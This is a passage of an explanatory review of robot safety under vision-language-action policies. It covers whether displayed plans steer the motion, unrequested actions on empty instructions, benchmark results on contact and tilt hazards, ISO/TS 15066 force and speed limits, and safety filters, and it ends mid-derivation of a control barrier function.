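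The same researchers trained a separate model to steer the text towards correct statements. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a smaller test of 100 episodes, the policy succeeded 86 times with its own text, 89 times with correct text, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with no text. Those differences could be due to chance.

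Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran their main experiment on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. They changed object names, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They did this in the instruction, the reasoning text or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
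|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to the wrong instruction, so the text influences the motion. But it didn't override the instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, and the actual gap was 38. In the other three LIBERO suites, wrong text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

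These findings are consistent with each other if the text mainly helps the policy choose a goal when the scene doesn't determine the goal. Correcting a statement about the gripper's current state would add little, because the policy already observes the gripper. An approver could then have more influence over which object the robot takes than over when it lets go, even if the same readable text describes both.

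Not every policy that writes its reasoning has this weakness. Karnik and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but the model had based its reasoning on the green light for traffic going straight. When the text was corrected, the car slowed towards a stop. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the text cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%.

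### When there is no valid step

A person who approves a plan presumably also expects the robot to stay still when no approved step applies. Jang and colleagues tested whether it does by sending six fine-tuned policies an empty instruction. They counted the robot as still only if the arm stayed within five centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task. None of the six stayed still in any of 200 episodes. Five completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, and the sixth nearly always reached out and touched the stove.

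Impossible instructions had a similar effect. The two versions of GR00T moved every time they were told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and they completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes, respectively. One version was also given instructions that named objects missing from the scene, and it completed a task in 63.5% of those episodes. If someone takes the mug before the robot starts its approved step, the robot may do something else that nobody approved.

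The simplest safeguard blocks all motion until a command arrives. It works for an empty instruction but lets through "do something" and "xxx", which produced about as many unrequested tasks as no instruction at all. The researchers tried three other methods:

- They opened each instruction with a line telling the robot not to move unless it had a task. It kept none of the policies still, and one policy's success on real tasks fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
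- They compared the first chunk for the given instruction with the first chunk for an empty one, and held the arm if the difference was no larger than noise usually produces. This worked well for five policies. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes.
- They fine-tuned GR00T to hold still when the instruction contained no task. The robot then completed nothing on such inputs and almost never touched anything, but in two of three training runs the arm often drifted. It still acted on every request for a missing object.

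Comparing first chunks is close to measuring S while the robot is in use, because it tests whether the words change the motion more than chance does. The method makes this comparison only once, at the start, so it does not check later whether the robot is still doing the requested task.

### What to test before relying on a displayed plan

Anyone who deploys such a robot can run tests like these without access to the model's internals, as long as they can change the step sent to the policy. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) describes a suitable design, which keeps the scene fixed and compares three instructions: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, and a version with a different meaning. The robot's behaviour should stay largely the same after the rewording but clearly change when the meaning does. Tests for the mug errand, with missing and empty steps added, might look like this.

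| Step sent to the policy, with the room and starting position unchanged | What should happen if the step controls the motion |
|---|---|
| "Set the mug down on the shelf" | About as much variation as between two runs of the original step |
| "Put the glass on the shelf" | The robot takes the glass |
| "Put the mug on the tray" | The mug ends up on the tray |
| "Put the teapot on the shelf", with no teapot in the room | The robot stays still |
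| No step at all | The robot stays still |

The tester should change only the step. If the policy also receives the person's original request, that request could be producing the right motion, so the tester would need to change the two separately, as Trinh and colleagues did. The tester should also run the tests in the rooms where the robot will work, because a policy that follows instructions in one layout may ignore them and repeat a habitual motion in another.

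Testers need to record whether the arm moved, what it touched and which task it finished, as well as the success rate for the requested task. With an empty instruction, one version of GR00T completed some task in 63.0% of episodes, but it completed the task that normally went with the starting position in only 6.5%. The lower figure alone would make the model look nearly inactive.

Each test needs many runs with different random noise, since Jang and colleagues found that the same starting position often led to different outcomes. Even if the robot took the glass in all 60 trials, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%. The tests also have to be repeated after every retraining. The three training runs meant to teach GR00T to hold still differed only in their random seed. Yet when the instruction contained no task, whatever its wording, one run kept the arm still in at least 87.5% of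 episodes and another in no more than 57%.

If a robot fails the test with the glass, its displayed plan may still predict well what it will do in a familiar kitchen, but the person can't use the plan to change what it does. Someone who notices that the tea is too hot and changes "mug" to "glass" on the screen might see the robot carry the mug anyway, and would need a stop button that cuts off the policy's commands.

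## Which hazards arise only in the motion?

A robot could pass all of these tests and still spill hot tea into the seated person's lap while carrying the mug to the shelf. The approved step would be worded the same whether or not the robot kept the mug level.

One way to test whether a hazard arises in the motion or in the approved plan is to compare the different ways the robot might move while the plan's wording, the room and the starting position stay the same. If the hazard appears in only some attempts, it arises in the motion. If it appears in every motion that carries out the step, it belongs to the plan, and only a different plan will remove it. The comparison has to include failed attempts, because some hazards, such as dropping the mug halfway, prevent the robot from completing the step.

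Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, collected 607 examples of the first kind by running π0.5 repeatedly on simulated tabletop tasks. Each example is a pair of runs that started from the same state and completed the task, but only one stayed within a set of safety limits. Nobody could have told the two runs apart by reading the instruction. Training the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair raised the share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, with no change to the wording of the instructions.

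The same study contains possible examples of the second kind. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues found the policy whose successful runs broke a limit least often. On 32 tasks, at least one policy never broke a limit in a successful run. But when the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke one. The hazard may be inherent in that task, or the policies may share a flaw. Fan and colleagues point out that their figure can't establish that the violation is unavoidable.

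### Hazards below the approved step

All the hazards in this table pass the test for the mug errand or a similar one.

| Hazard | Choice that causes it | Sensor or check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a person or an object outside the task | Path and speed of the hand, forearm and elbow | Depth cameras that track people and objects, compared with the position of the whole arm |
| Pinching or crushing a body part | Where the arm closes a gap, and how hard it keeps pushing after contact | Joint torque sensors or touch-sensitive skin |
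| Dropping the held object | Grasp point, grip force, moment of release | Fingertip slip sensors, or a sudden change in the load on the wrist |
| Spilling or tilting it | Wrist angle, acceleration, braking | Tilt calculated from the joint angles; an accelerometer |
| Carrying a blade or hot liquid past a person | Path, height, direction of the blade | Person tracking, combined with a record of what the hand holds |
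| Breaking the held object | Commanded gripper opening and stiffness | Fingertip force or motor current, with a limit for that object |
| Unstable placement | Position on the shelf, height and angle at release | Wrist load, to confirm that the shelf bears the weight; an image after the hand withdraws |

The first hazard is that parts of the robot other than its hand can hit nearby objects. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, gives the example of a robot that reaches for a dish while its forearm knocks over a nearby glass. In simulated tests with such an object near the task, π0.5 completed 62.93% of episodes but disturbed the object in 65.62%. More than half of the completed episodes included a collision.

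With the same instructions and starting scenes, how often the policy hit the object depended on how far the object slid. The policy hit it in 72.8% of episodes when the object slid 5 centimetres and stopped, but in 46.0% when it slid 30 centimetres.

One sensor can't cover the whole table. A wrist camera may never show the forearm, and an ordinary camera can't measure grip force. Pixel's camera-only policy would have to infer a crushing grip from a bulging paper cup. A tilt sensor would work well for the tea, but only if the software had data showing that the mug was full.

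### Hazards that a reviewer can catch

Some hazards are present in every motion that achieves a step, so a person who reads the plan can catch them. "Pour the bleach into the bucket of ammonia cleaner" is dangerous however smoothly the robot pours, because the two chemicals react to give off toxic gas. The same is true of some hazards of order, such as wiping out a toaster before unplugging it. Review still depends on informative wording, since "Pour the left bottle into the bucket" describes the same act as the first example without identifying the chemicals.

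If the step is "bring the knife to the table", the danger depends on both the object and the path. A spoon could follow the same path harmlessly, and the robot could carry the knife more safely by holding it low, pointing down, on the side away from people. A reviewer can tell that this step needs care but can't tell whether the robot will move carefully. The mug is similar, except that the reviewer can't tell from the word "mug" that the contents are hot.

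Mixed cases count as hazards of the motion under the test, because the same wording can lead to a safe motion or a dangerous one. But a reviewer can also deal with them by changing the object, for example by asking for a butter knife or for the tea in a flask.

### What motion-level benchmarks measure

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 simulated tasks that cover both kinds of hazard. Four of the five groups concern motion: grasping an object by a safe part, working alongside a simulated person, reaching around clutter, and moving past a human hand that is holding something. A run ends and counts as a failure if the robot touches a protected object or presses too hard with the gripper. In the fifth, a model receives a picture and a request and must decide whether to refuse.

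The researchers trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. To make each demonstration, a person marked a few key poses for the task, such as the grasp and the release, and a conventional motion planner filled in paths around the obstacles. π0.5 did best overall. On the hardest level, which used objects, hand poses or phrasings missing from the training data, π0.5 succeeded in 83.3% of runs alongside a person but only 51.3% of runs past an occupied hand.

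In the runs past the hand, π0.5 collided in 10.0% and failed without a collision in nearly 39%. Cui and colleagues observed arms that stalled, wavered until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object. The conventional planner, which had exact information about the scene, succeeded in 87.0% of runs without a single collision. Most of these tasks could therefore be completed safely, though the policy didn't always do so.

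The demonstrations made a large difference. In a separate comparison, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of runs without training on the benchmark and in 60.3% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. In the clutter tasks, rearranging the objects raised the fully trained policy's collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%.

SafeVLA-Bench takes a different approach and adds safety scores to existing tasks. Fan and colleagues recorded 24 VLA policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and checked each run against up to eight limits. They switched off any limit that a task requires the robot to break, such as the tilt limit when it slides a wine bottle into a rack. These were the results for four of the limits, counting only runs where the limit applied:

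| What the robot did | LIBERO, share of runs | RoboCasa-365, share of runs | Median length of the longest breach, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made contact at more than 200 newtons | 12.2% | 40.3% | 0.05 s and 0.2 s |
| Moved an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% | 2.1 s and 2.4 s |
| Tilted a carried object by more than 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% | 1.2 s and 2.9 s |
| Hit itself | 1.9% | 3.6% | 1.0 s and 0.4 s |

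Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe, and the successes of more skilled policies weren't much safer. Across five policies tested together on that benchmark, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%.

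How long a breach lasts affects whether a monitor that works from images can catch it. A force spike lasting a twentieth of a second would usually fall between frames of the one-frame-per-second video that Google's planner receives, and the force wouldn't be visible anyway. A tilt lasting a second or two should appear in that video, but Pixel's six-second checks could miss it. A displaced salt shaker is the easiest to catch, because it usually stays where the robot pushed it.

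These percentages depend heavily on where the limits are set, and some violations, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres, are too minor to call accidents. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons lowers the unsafe share of RoboCasa-365 successes from 45.9% to 25.5% on average. Relaxing all the main limits together lowers it to 19.0%, and lowers the LIBERO figure from 19.6% to 2.4%. The simulator also estimates brief impacts poorly, and the scenes contain no people, heat or flowing liquid, so a 15° tilt stands in for a spill.

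The problem also occurs outside simulation. In a small trial on a physical arm, Fan and colleagues scored only two types of hazard and found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

### What ASIMOV-Agentic tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark is aimed at the reasoning model above the policy. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it covers four abilities:

- refusing tasks that violate the robot's operating constraints;
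- triggering an intervention, such as a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- keeping infeasible or unfamiliar tasks away from the VLA model;
- asking a person for help when the instruction or the scene is unclear.

Parada introduced the benchmark alongside Gemini Robotics 2, and Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2 refers readers to a separate safety technical report for the evaluations. In related results, Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. Its success detection also now works on raw video, so it can catch spills and slips during a task.

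Intervention is the only one of the four abilities that acts on a motion already under way. The other three concern whether to start the task, and "put the mug on the shelf" is a permitted, feasible and clear request. The same call to the VLA model would start both the slow, level carry and the quick swing past the sitter's face.

A proximity stop doesn't solve the mug problem either. The shelf is beside the chair, so the area won't be clear until the sitter gets up. If the stop distance is large, the robot never delivers the tea. If it is small enough to allow the delivery, it may allow the quick swing too. Spill detection would help with cleanup, but it can't prevent the spill because it works only after the tea has left the mug.

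The model card prohibits safety-critical uses, including those in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Carrying hot tea past a seated person is arguably such a use.

### How an error passes between layers

In their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) sort safety measures by whether they act on the plan, the policy's proposed actions, or the robot during execution. They argue that a measure at only one of these points can't show that the whole robot is safe, because errors at one stage can cause problems at later stages. A plausible misreading of the goal can produce an unsafe plan, and a valid plan can still lead to unsafe actions or to contact from which the robot can't recover. An early mistake may also stay hidden until a later contact with an object.

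Suppose the planner views the mug from the side, classifies it as empty and outputs the usual step. The policy grips the mug at a slant, which would be fine if it were empty, and some tea runs down the outside. The wet mug slips slightly as the robot carries it, so it ends up near the edge of the shelf. The monitor detects the mug on the shelf in an image and reports success. Ten minutes later, the robot puts a book on the same shelf and nudges the mug into the sitter's lap.

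Each layer met its own criterion until the mug fell. The person who approved "put the book on the shelf" would have had little reason to consider a mug of tea. So the test for motion-level hazards sometimes has to cover more than one step, because a bad placement in one step can injure someone in a later one.

Separate tests of each layer tend to miss such chains. Cui and colleagues tested refusals on two reasoning models and motion on eight VLA models, but did not combine any of them in one robot. Kim and colleagues write that the field's persistent gaps include limited evidence for safety at the policy stage and weak formal support for long, contact-heavy tasks.

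### Could a good planner name the hazards in advance?

A capable planner could probably anticipate many of these dangers. A current reasoning model given an image of a steaming mug and an occupied chair should be able to infer that the tea might spill on someone. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, describes how planning can turn safety requirements into preconditions, ordering rules, authorisation checks, steps that reduce risk, and conditions that must hold at the end. For the mug, the planner might check how full it is before lifting it and confirm afterwards that it is well back from the edge.

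This works best when the planner changes what the robot does. "Put a lid on the mug" is an ordinary step with a visible result, and carrying the mug at a tilt does far less harm with the lid on. Waiting for the tea to cool or asking the sitter to move for a moment has a similar effect. These steps make a bad motion less dangerous without relying on the policy to avoid it.

Adding words about how to move is less dependable. The planner could write "carry the mug slowly and keep it level", and an approver would welcome that. But the policy has had no chance to learn what such words require if the demonstrations never linked them to different motions. Some of the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested reached for the usual object even when the instruction named another, and it seems unlikely that policies would follow an adverb more reliably.

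The planner also has to write the plan before some of the relevant facts exist. It can't predict that the controller will swing the elbow out at a particular moment, or that the sitter will reach for a magazine. A general warning that the arm might hit something would apply to almost every step, so people would soon stop reading it.

The reasoning model can miss even foreseeable hazards. In the refusal tasks of LIBERO-Safety, one model refused 80% of openly harmful requests but only 20% of those with a subtle trap, and the other refused 56% and 36% respectively. Both are small models, so frontier planners may well do better. But *LEASH* (2026) tested six models in control of robots on the RoboRisk safety benchmark and found harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. The range suggests that the choice of planner matters a great deal. The benchmark presumably contains more hazards than an ordinary kitchen,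 though, so these rates don't predict how often accidents would happen at home.

A specific warning still helps an approver. Someone who reads "the tea is hot and the path passes the chair" can ask for the lid or carry the mug over themselves.

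## Do learned policies keep to contact force and speed limits?

A robot carrying a mug of tea to a shelf can hit a seated person with its forearm. In factories, where people increasingly work beside robot arms without a fence, safety engineers use a table of the forces that each part of the body can take and a formula that converts each force into a speed. The same limits could be used to judge a robot at home. But most learned policies output positions, and their usual training includes neither the table nor the formula. The few studies that have measured contact forces under learned policies used other limits, so it is still largely unknown whether such policies keep to the limits for the human body.

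### Limits for working beside people

The table comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. It sets out four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. In two of them, the robot either stands still under monitoring while the person is close, or moves only as the person guides it by hand. The other two apply to a robot that moves by itself near someone:

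- Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to avoid contact.
- Under power and force limiting, contact may happen, but the robot has to move gently enough to keep it within the limits for the body part it could hit.

Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to keep its distance from the person. Suppose the sitter leans forward at 1 metre per second and the robot, moving at 0.5 metres per second, takes half a second to stop. The gap between them could shrink by up to 75 centimetres in that time, before any allowance for sensor error. Power and force limiting suits this task better, because the shelf is beside the chair and a robot that kept this distance could not deliver the tea.

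The specification sets limits for two kinds of contact. Transient contact is a knock lasting less than half a second, from which the body part can recoil. Quasi-static contact is a sustained press or clamp, such as a hand trapped between the robot and the shelf. The specification allows twice as much force in transient contact, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the limit is the same for both.

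In 2025 these limits moved into ISO 10218-2, the standard for setting up industrial robot systems. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that its Annex M contains the contact methods unchanged. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance. But according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the main text of the new edition requires the company that sets up the robot to measure contact forces and pressures, and Annex N describes how.

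The revision also dropped the idea of a collaborative robot. Only an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in one place, can now count as collaborative. This definition fits learned policies poorly, because the motion they produce is part of the application and changes from run to run.

### From a force to a speed

The speed limit follows from a simple model of a collision. Part of the robot, with effective mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part of effective mass m_H, which is at rest. The tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues derive the limit in steps:

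1. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½ m v². Here m is the reduced mass, m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. The spring has stored that energy. A spring that pushes back with force F holds F² / 2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the highest permitted force, gives the highest permitted speed:

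v = F / √(k m)

The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, so it makes no difference whether the robot and the body part then bounce apart.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms and a hand of 0.6 kilograms, the reduced mass is 10 × 0.6 / 10.6, or about 0.57 kilograms. The hand's stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre. Dividing the transient limit of 280 newtons by the square root of the reduced mass times the stiffness, about 206, gives a maximum speed of 1.36 metres per second.

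| Body part | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit from the sustained force | Speed limit from the transient force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.68 m/s | 1.36 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.31 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The commonly cited speeds of 1.4 metres per second for the hand and 0.6 for the chest apply to a brief knock. If the robot could trap the body part, these speeds are at least twice as high as they should be.

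The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but the robot is allowed to move faster near the hand because the hand is light and moves away when hit. The face has the lowest limit. A robot that might hit the sitter's face would have to move at about a tenth of the speed that the formula allows near a free hand. At that speed, carrying something three metres would take 22 seconds, compared with about 5 at the chest's transient limit. Most people would probably accept a 22-second wait for a cup of tea, but not such slow speeds for everything the robot does.

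### How sound are the limits?

According to the specification, the data behind its force limits are sparse, and later studies may change the values. Much of the table comes from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain usually starts well before injury, so the limits are somewhat cautious. But healthy adults poorly represent the frail or very young people who may be near a household robot.

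Many roboticists think the resulting speeds are too low. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit "severely conservative". One reason is that the specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of the load. For an arm with 19 kilograms of moving parts holding a half-kilogram mug, the estimate is 10 kilograms in any posture. The mass a person would feel in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and is often much lower.

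Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this caution slows a Franka Panda, a common research arm. If the robot can't detect which body part it might hit and can't rule out trapping someone, its speed limit is 0.10 metres per second, because the limit has to be set for trapping a person's face. The arm could move more than ten times as fast if its effective mass were known, its sensors showed that only an arm or the torso was within reach, and trapping could be ruled out.

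The same review finds cases where the limits may be too loose. In some postures the simple mass estimate is too low, so the permitted speed is too high. Clamping is a larger concern, because the formula assumes that the body part can move away, and a hand trapped against the shelf can't. All the robot's kinetic energy then goes into compressing the tissue, and the reduced mass in the formula becomes the robot's full effective mass. For the 10-kilogram robot, the limit for a trapped hand falls to 140 / √(75,000 × 10), or 0.16 metres per second, compared with 0.68 under the specification's own method. So the limits could be needlessly strict when the arm passes through open space and too lax when it reaches the shelf to put down the mug.

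The specification limits pressure as well as force, so a narrow edge such as the rim of a mug has to move more slowly than a padded forearm. None of these limits covers heat, so a robot could touch the sitter's chest at a permitted speed and still scald them.

### Why force doesn't appear in the policy's output

An arm that follows position targets pushes like a spring, as Pixel's joint equation showed. Its force is roughly its stiffness times its distance from the target. The policy sets only the target, so its output includes no limit on force.

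For example, suppose the arm has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre at the hand, and the target moves at 0.3 metres per second, just within the stricter speed limit for the chest. The hand meets the sitter's chest, and the chair back stops the sitter from moving away, but the target keeps moving. After a little under half a second, it is 14 centimetres past the point where the hand stopped, and the push reaches the table's sustained limit of 140 newtons. By the end of a one-second chunk, the push would be about 300 newtons, roughly twice that limit, if the motors can deliver that much, even though the robot kept to the speed limit throughout. These figures ignore damping and the give of the chest.

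Engineers can enforce a speed cap beneath the policy with a control barrier function, but the formula for v covers only the first impact, so the cap does not limit the push that follows. A softer arm would reduce that push. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the same chunk would end at about 60 newtons. But a softer arm follows its targets less closely, which makes it harder to keep a full mug level or push a plug into a socket.

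Many policies, like Pixel's camera-only one, also lack the sensors to detect the problem. Training on human demonstrations doesn't necessarily provide the missing force data, because a video of someone gently setting down a mug doesn't record how hard they pressed.

The frequent contacts above 200 newtons in SafeVLA-Bench suggest that these policies do little to regulate force. That threshold is higher than the limit for sustained contact for ten of the twelve body regions in the specification's table. But the simulated robots were hitting objects, mostly too briefly to count as sustained contact, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen to a person.

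### A 30-newton limit for objects

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, tested how policies trained without a force limit perform under one. They ran three VLA models on eight simulated tasks with a lot of contact, such as inserting a peg, opening a drawer and putting a mug in a microwave. A run ended and counted as a failure if the force at the wrist exceeded 30 newtons in three consecutive readings.

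With their usual controllers, the policies succeeded in 9.86% of runs on average, and in some tasks they never succeeded. The highest success rate on any task was 54%. When plugging in a charger, operating a drawer or pushing a plate, the robot often exceeded the force limit, which ended the run.

The researchers then replaced the controller without changing the policies. About once a second, a general vision-language model receives camera images, the task and the measured force. It classifies the robot's current phase as free motion, approach, contact or retreat, and sets a stiffness for each direction, keeping the arm stiff in free motion and soft in contact. A faster loop, running 1,000 times a second on the real robot, can cut the stiffness to as little as a fifth if the force gets too high. This loop matters most for safety because a force spike can start and end between two of the model's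 updates.

With the adaptor, average success under the limit rose to only 17.29%, though the best task reached 76%. Zhang and colleagues also describe fewer force violations, and say most of the remaining failures came from slips and small misalignments. But their published success percentages don't separate runs that ended because of force from runs in which the robot missed, so readers can't calculate a violation rate from them.

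The 30-newton threshold is meant to protect the objects and the robot. It isn't an injury limit, even though it is less than half the specification's limit for the face. It doesn't depend on contact area, and it excludes spikes that last only one or two readings, which is how a knock on the head might appear. The sensor is at the wrist, so it would not register a forearm pressing on someone's shoulder.

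### A shield that keeps the model away from the motors

Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, took more control away from the model. Their VLA model doesn't command the motion directly. It proposes which object to work on, what stage the task has reached and how the arm should yield to contact, expressed as a virtual mass, damping and stiffness. A conventional program running 250 times a second checks the proposal and changes it where necessary:

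1. It brings each value into a permitted range.
2. It adds damping if the virtual mass would otherwise rise too fast.
3. It charges any increase in mass or stiffness to an "energy tank", a running account of how much energy such changes may add. If the account is low, the change happens only in part.
4. It monitors force and torque separately. By default, it slows the arm at a sideways force of 15 newtons and stops it at 25.

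The first three steps are meant to keep the arm passive, which roughly means it can't keep adding energy to whatever it touches. In 1,000 simulated tests with deliberately bad proposals, the program violated the passivity condition in 50.5% of tests without the correction and in none with it.

Cao and colleagues also measured how often a whole trial stayed within both the passivity condition and the force and torque limits. In simulated trials, they compared their system with ordinary policies that command motion directly:

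| Policy | Task success | Trials within limits | Trials within limits after adding a safety correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| ACT | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Octo | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| PaCo-VLA | 73.6% | Not applicable | 100% |

Octo, which like ACT is an older learned policy, got a perfect safety score but never completed the task, so the score means little. Force records need to be reported with success rates, because otherwise a robot that barely touches anything will seem the safest.

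On a real arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials without exceeding a force threshold. A conventional controller with an energy tank did so in 18.

The shield guaranteed passivity, but keeping the force down still depended partly on sensible proposals from the model. In another simulated experiment, the researchers left the shield in place and replaced the model's proposals with random ones. Only 79.2% of trials stayed within the limits, compared with all of them when the real model had correct inputs. Zanella and colleagues warn against confusing passivity with limited force, because a passive robot can still release a dangerous amount of stored energy in a short time.

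Like the 30-newton limit, these thresholds were chosen for the task. The tests involved connectors, wiping and an electric-car charging plug, with no people in the robot's path.

### Contact with a simulated body

The closest study to a test on people, *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), simulates robot-assisted bathing. It models a person lying in bed, with soft tissue and joints that move when pushed, and matches the tissue's response to measurements from a real arm pressing on a medical training manikin. The robot had to touch, push or scrub the forearm, upper arm or abdomen.

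The researchers based their force limits on a separate study of when pressure starts to hurt, which found thresholds of 100 newtons for muscle on the forearm and upper arm and 60 for the abdomen. They allowed 35% of those values, or 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen. The ISO table allows 160 newtons on the forearm and 110 on the abdomen in sustained contact. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different ways of pressing on the body. Still, it is uncomfortable that the table permits forces so far above one study's pain threshold.

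The researchers ran each of three systems 140 times. The most successful, in which a language model chose among scripted motions, completed the task in 72.9% of runs, but did so within the force limit in only 56.4%. VoxPoser, which uses language and vision models to plan a path, stayed within the limit in every successful run but succeeded in only 27.9% of runs. It often failed because it pressed too lightly to scrub or push.

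π0.5 was the only end-to-end learned policy. It completed one run out of 140 by the basic measure, and none in which it touched the correct part of the body. In 106 runs it failed to make contact with the target or anything else that counted, and in 30 it touched the wrong place, with a median peak force of 15.4 newtons. He and colleagues used a public version of the model without any training for the job, so the result is no verdict on what a trained policy could do. It does show why force can't be the only measure: 15 newtons is gentle, but not if the robot was asked to wash an arm and touched the face.

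None of these three studies measured a learned policy against the ISO force and pressure limits, either on a person or on a measuring device like the one Annex N describes. Such a test seems feasible. A tester could put the device where the sitter's chest or hand would be, run the mug errand many times from different starting positions, and record the first peak and the push that follows. For a fixed program, testing the few points where the arm could meet a person may be enough. A learned policy can take a different path to the shelf each time, so the tester would need enough runs to estimate how often the policy exceeds the limits.

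### Humanoids and robot hands

The standard that now contains these limits does not cover household robots. Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 1 of the 2025 edition, which covers the robot itself, excludes consumer products for the home, service robots that deal with the public and robots for healthcare. It also excludes applications with mobile platforms. Designers can still use the limits as a guide, but they were worked out for industrial arms.

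The method is harder to apply to a walking robot because its whole body moves. Applying the half-the-moving-mass rule to a 60-kilogram humanoid gives an effective mass of 30 kilograms. This lowers the speed limit for transient contact with a person's chest from 0.63 to 0.43 metres per second, but hardly changes the limit for a person's hand. It is doubtful that the rule is meaningful for a robot on two legs. A fixed arm that loses power usually stays in place or sags, but a humanoid may fall on someone, and limiting the speed of its hand won't prevent that.

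In November 2025, CNBC reported that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, had sued the company in federal court in California. Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. No court had ruled on the claims when CNBC reported them, and they are not evidence of what the robots would do in a home.

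Hands with several fingers can also pinch people. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of the field, concludes that completing a task isn't enough to show that such a hand behaves correctly physically or is ready for use. The robot could put the mug on the shelf and still hurt someone. If the sitter reaches for the handle as the robot lets go, a finger could get caught between the robot's thumb and the mug. The finger can't recoil, so this is the clamped case, where the ISO method may already be too lax. A force sensor at the wrist may not help, because the thumb and the opposing fingers push against each other and their forces largely cancel out there. The reading could stay well under 30 newtons while the hand crushed the finger.

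## What can a safety filter beneath the policy guarantee?

Engineers can place a safety filter between the policy and the motors to impose limits that the policy never learned. The filter is an ordinary program that checks each command and changes any that would break a limit. PaCo-VLA's shield did this for stiffness and force, but most filters for VLA models try to keep the arm from hitting things. They use a method from control theory with a sound mathematical proof, but the proof assumes a simplified robot and a filter that has exact data on everything in the room.

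### The safe set and the nearest safe command

Suppose someone has set a limit for the mug errand: the robot must stay at least half a metre from the sitter's head. A control barrier function (CBF), written h(x), expresses the limit as a number that depends on the state x of the robot and its surroundings:

h(x) = distance from the robot to the sitter's head − 0.5 m

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set as every state in which h(x) is at or above zero. To keep the robot inside this set, the filter limits how fast h can fall:

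rate of change of h ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant gain. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly, but at the limit it must not fall, and if the robot has crossed the limit, h must rise.

Many commands usually meet this condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the command u_policy that the policy produced:

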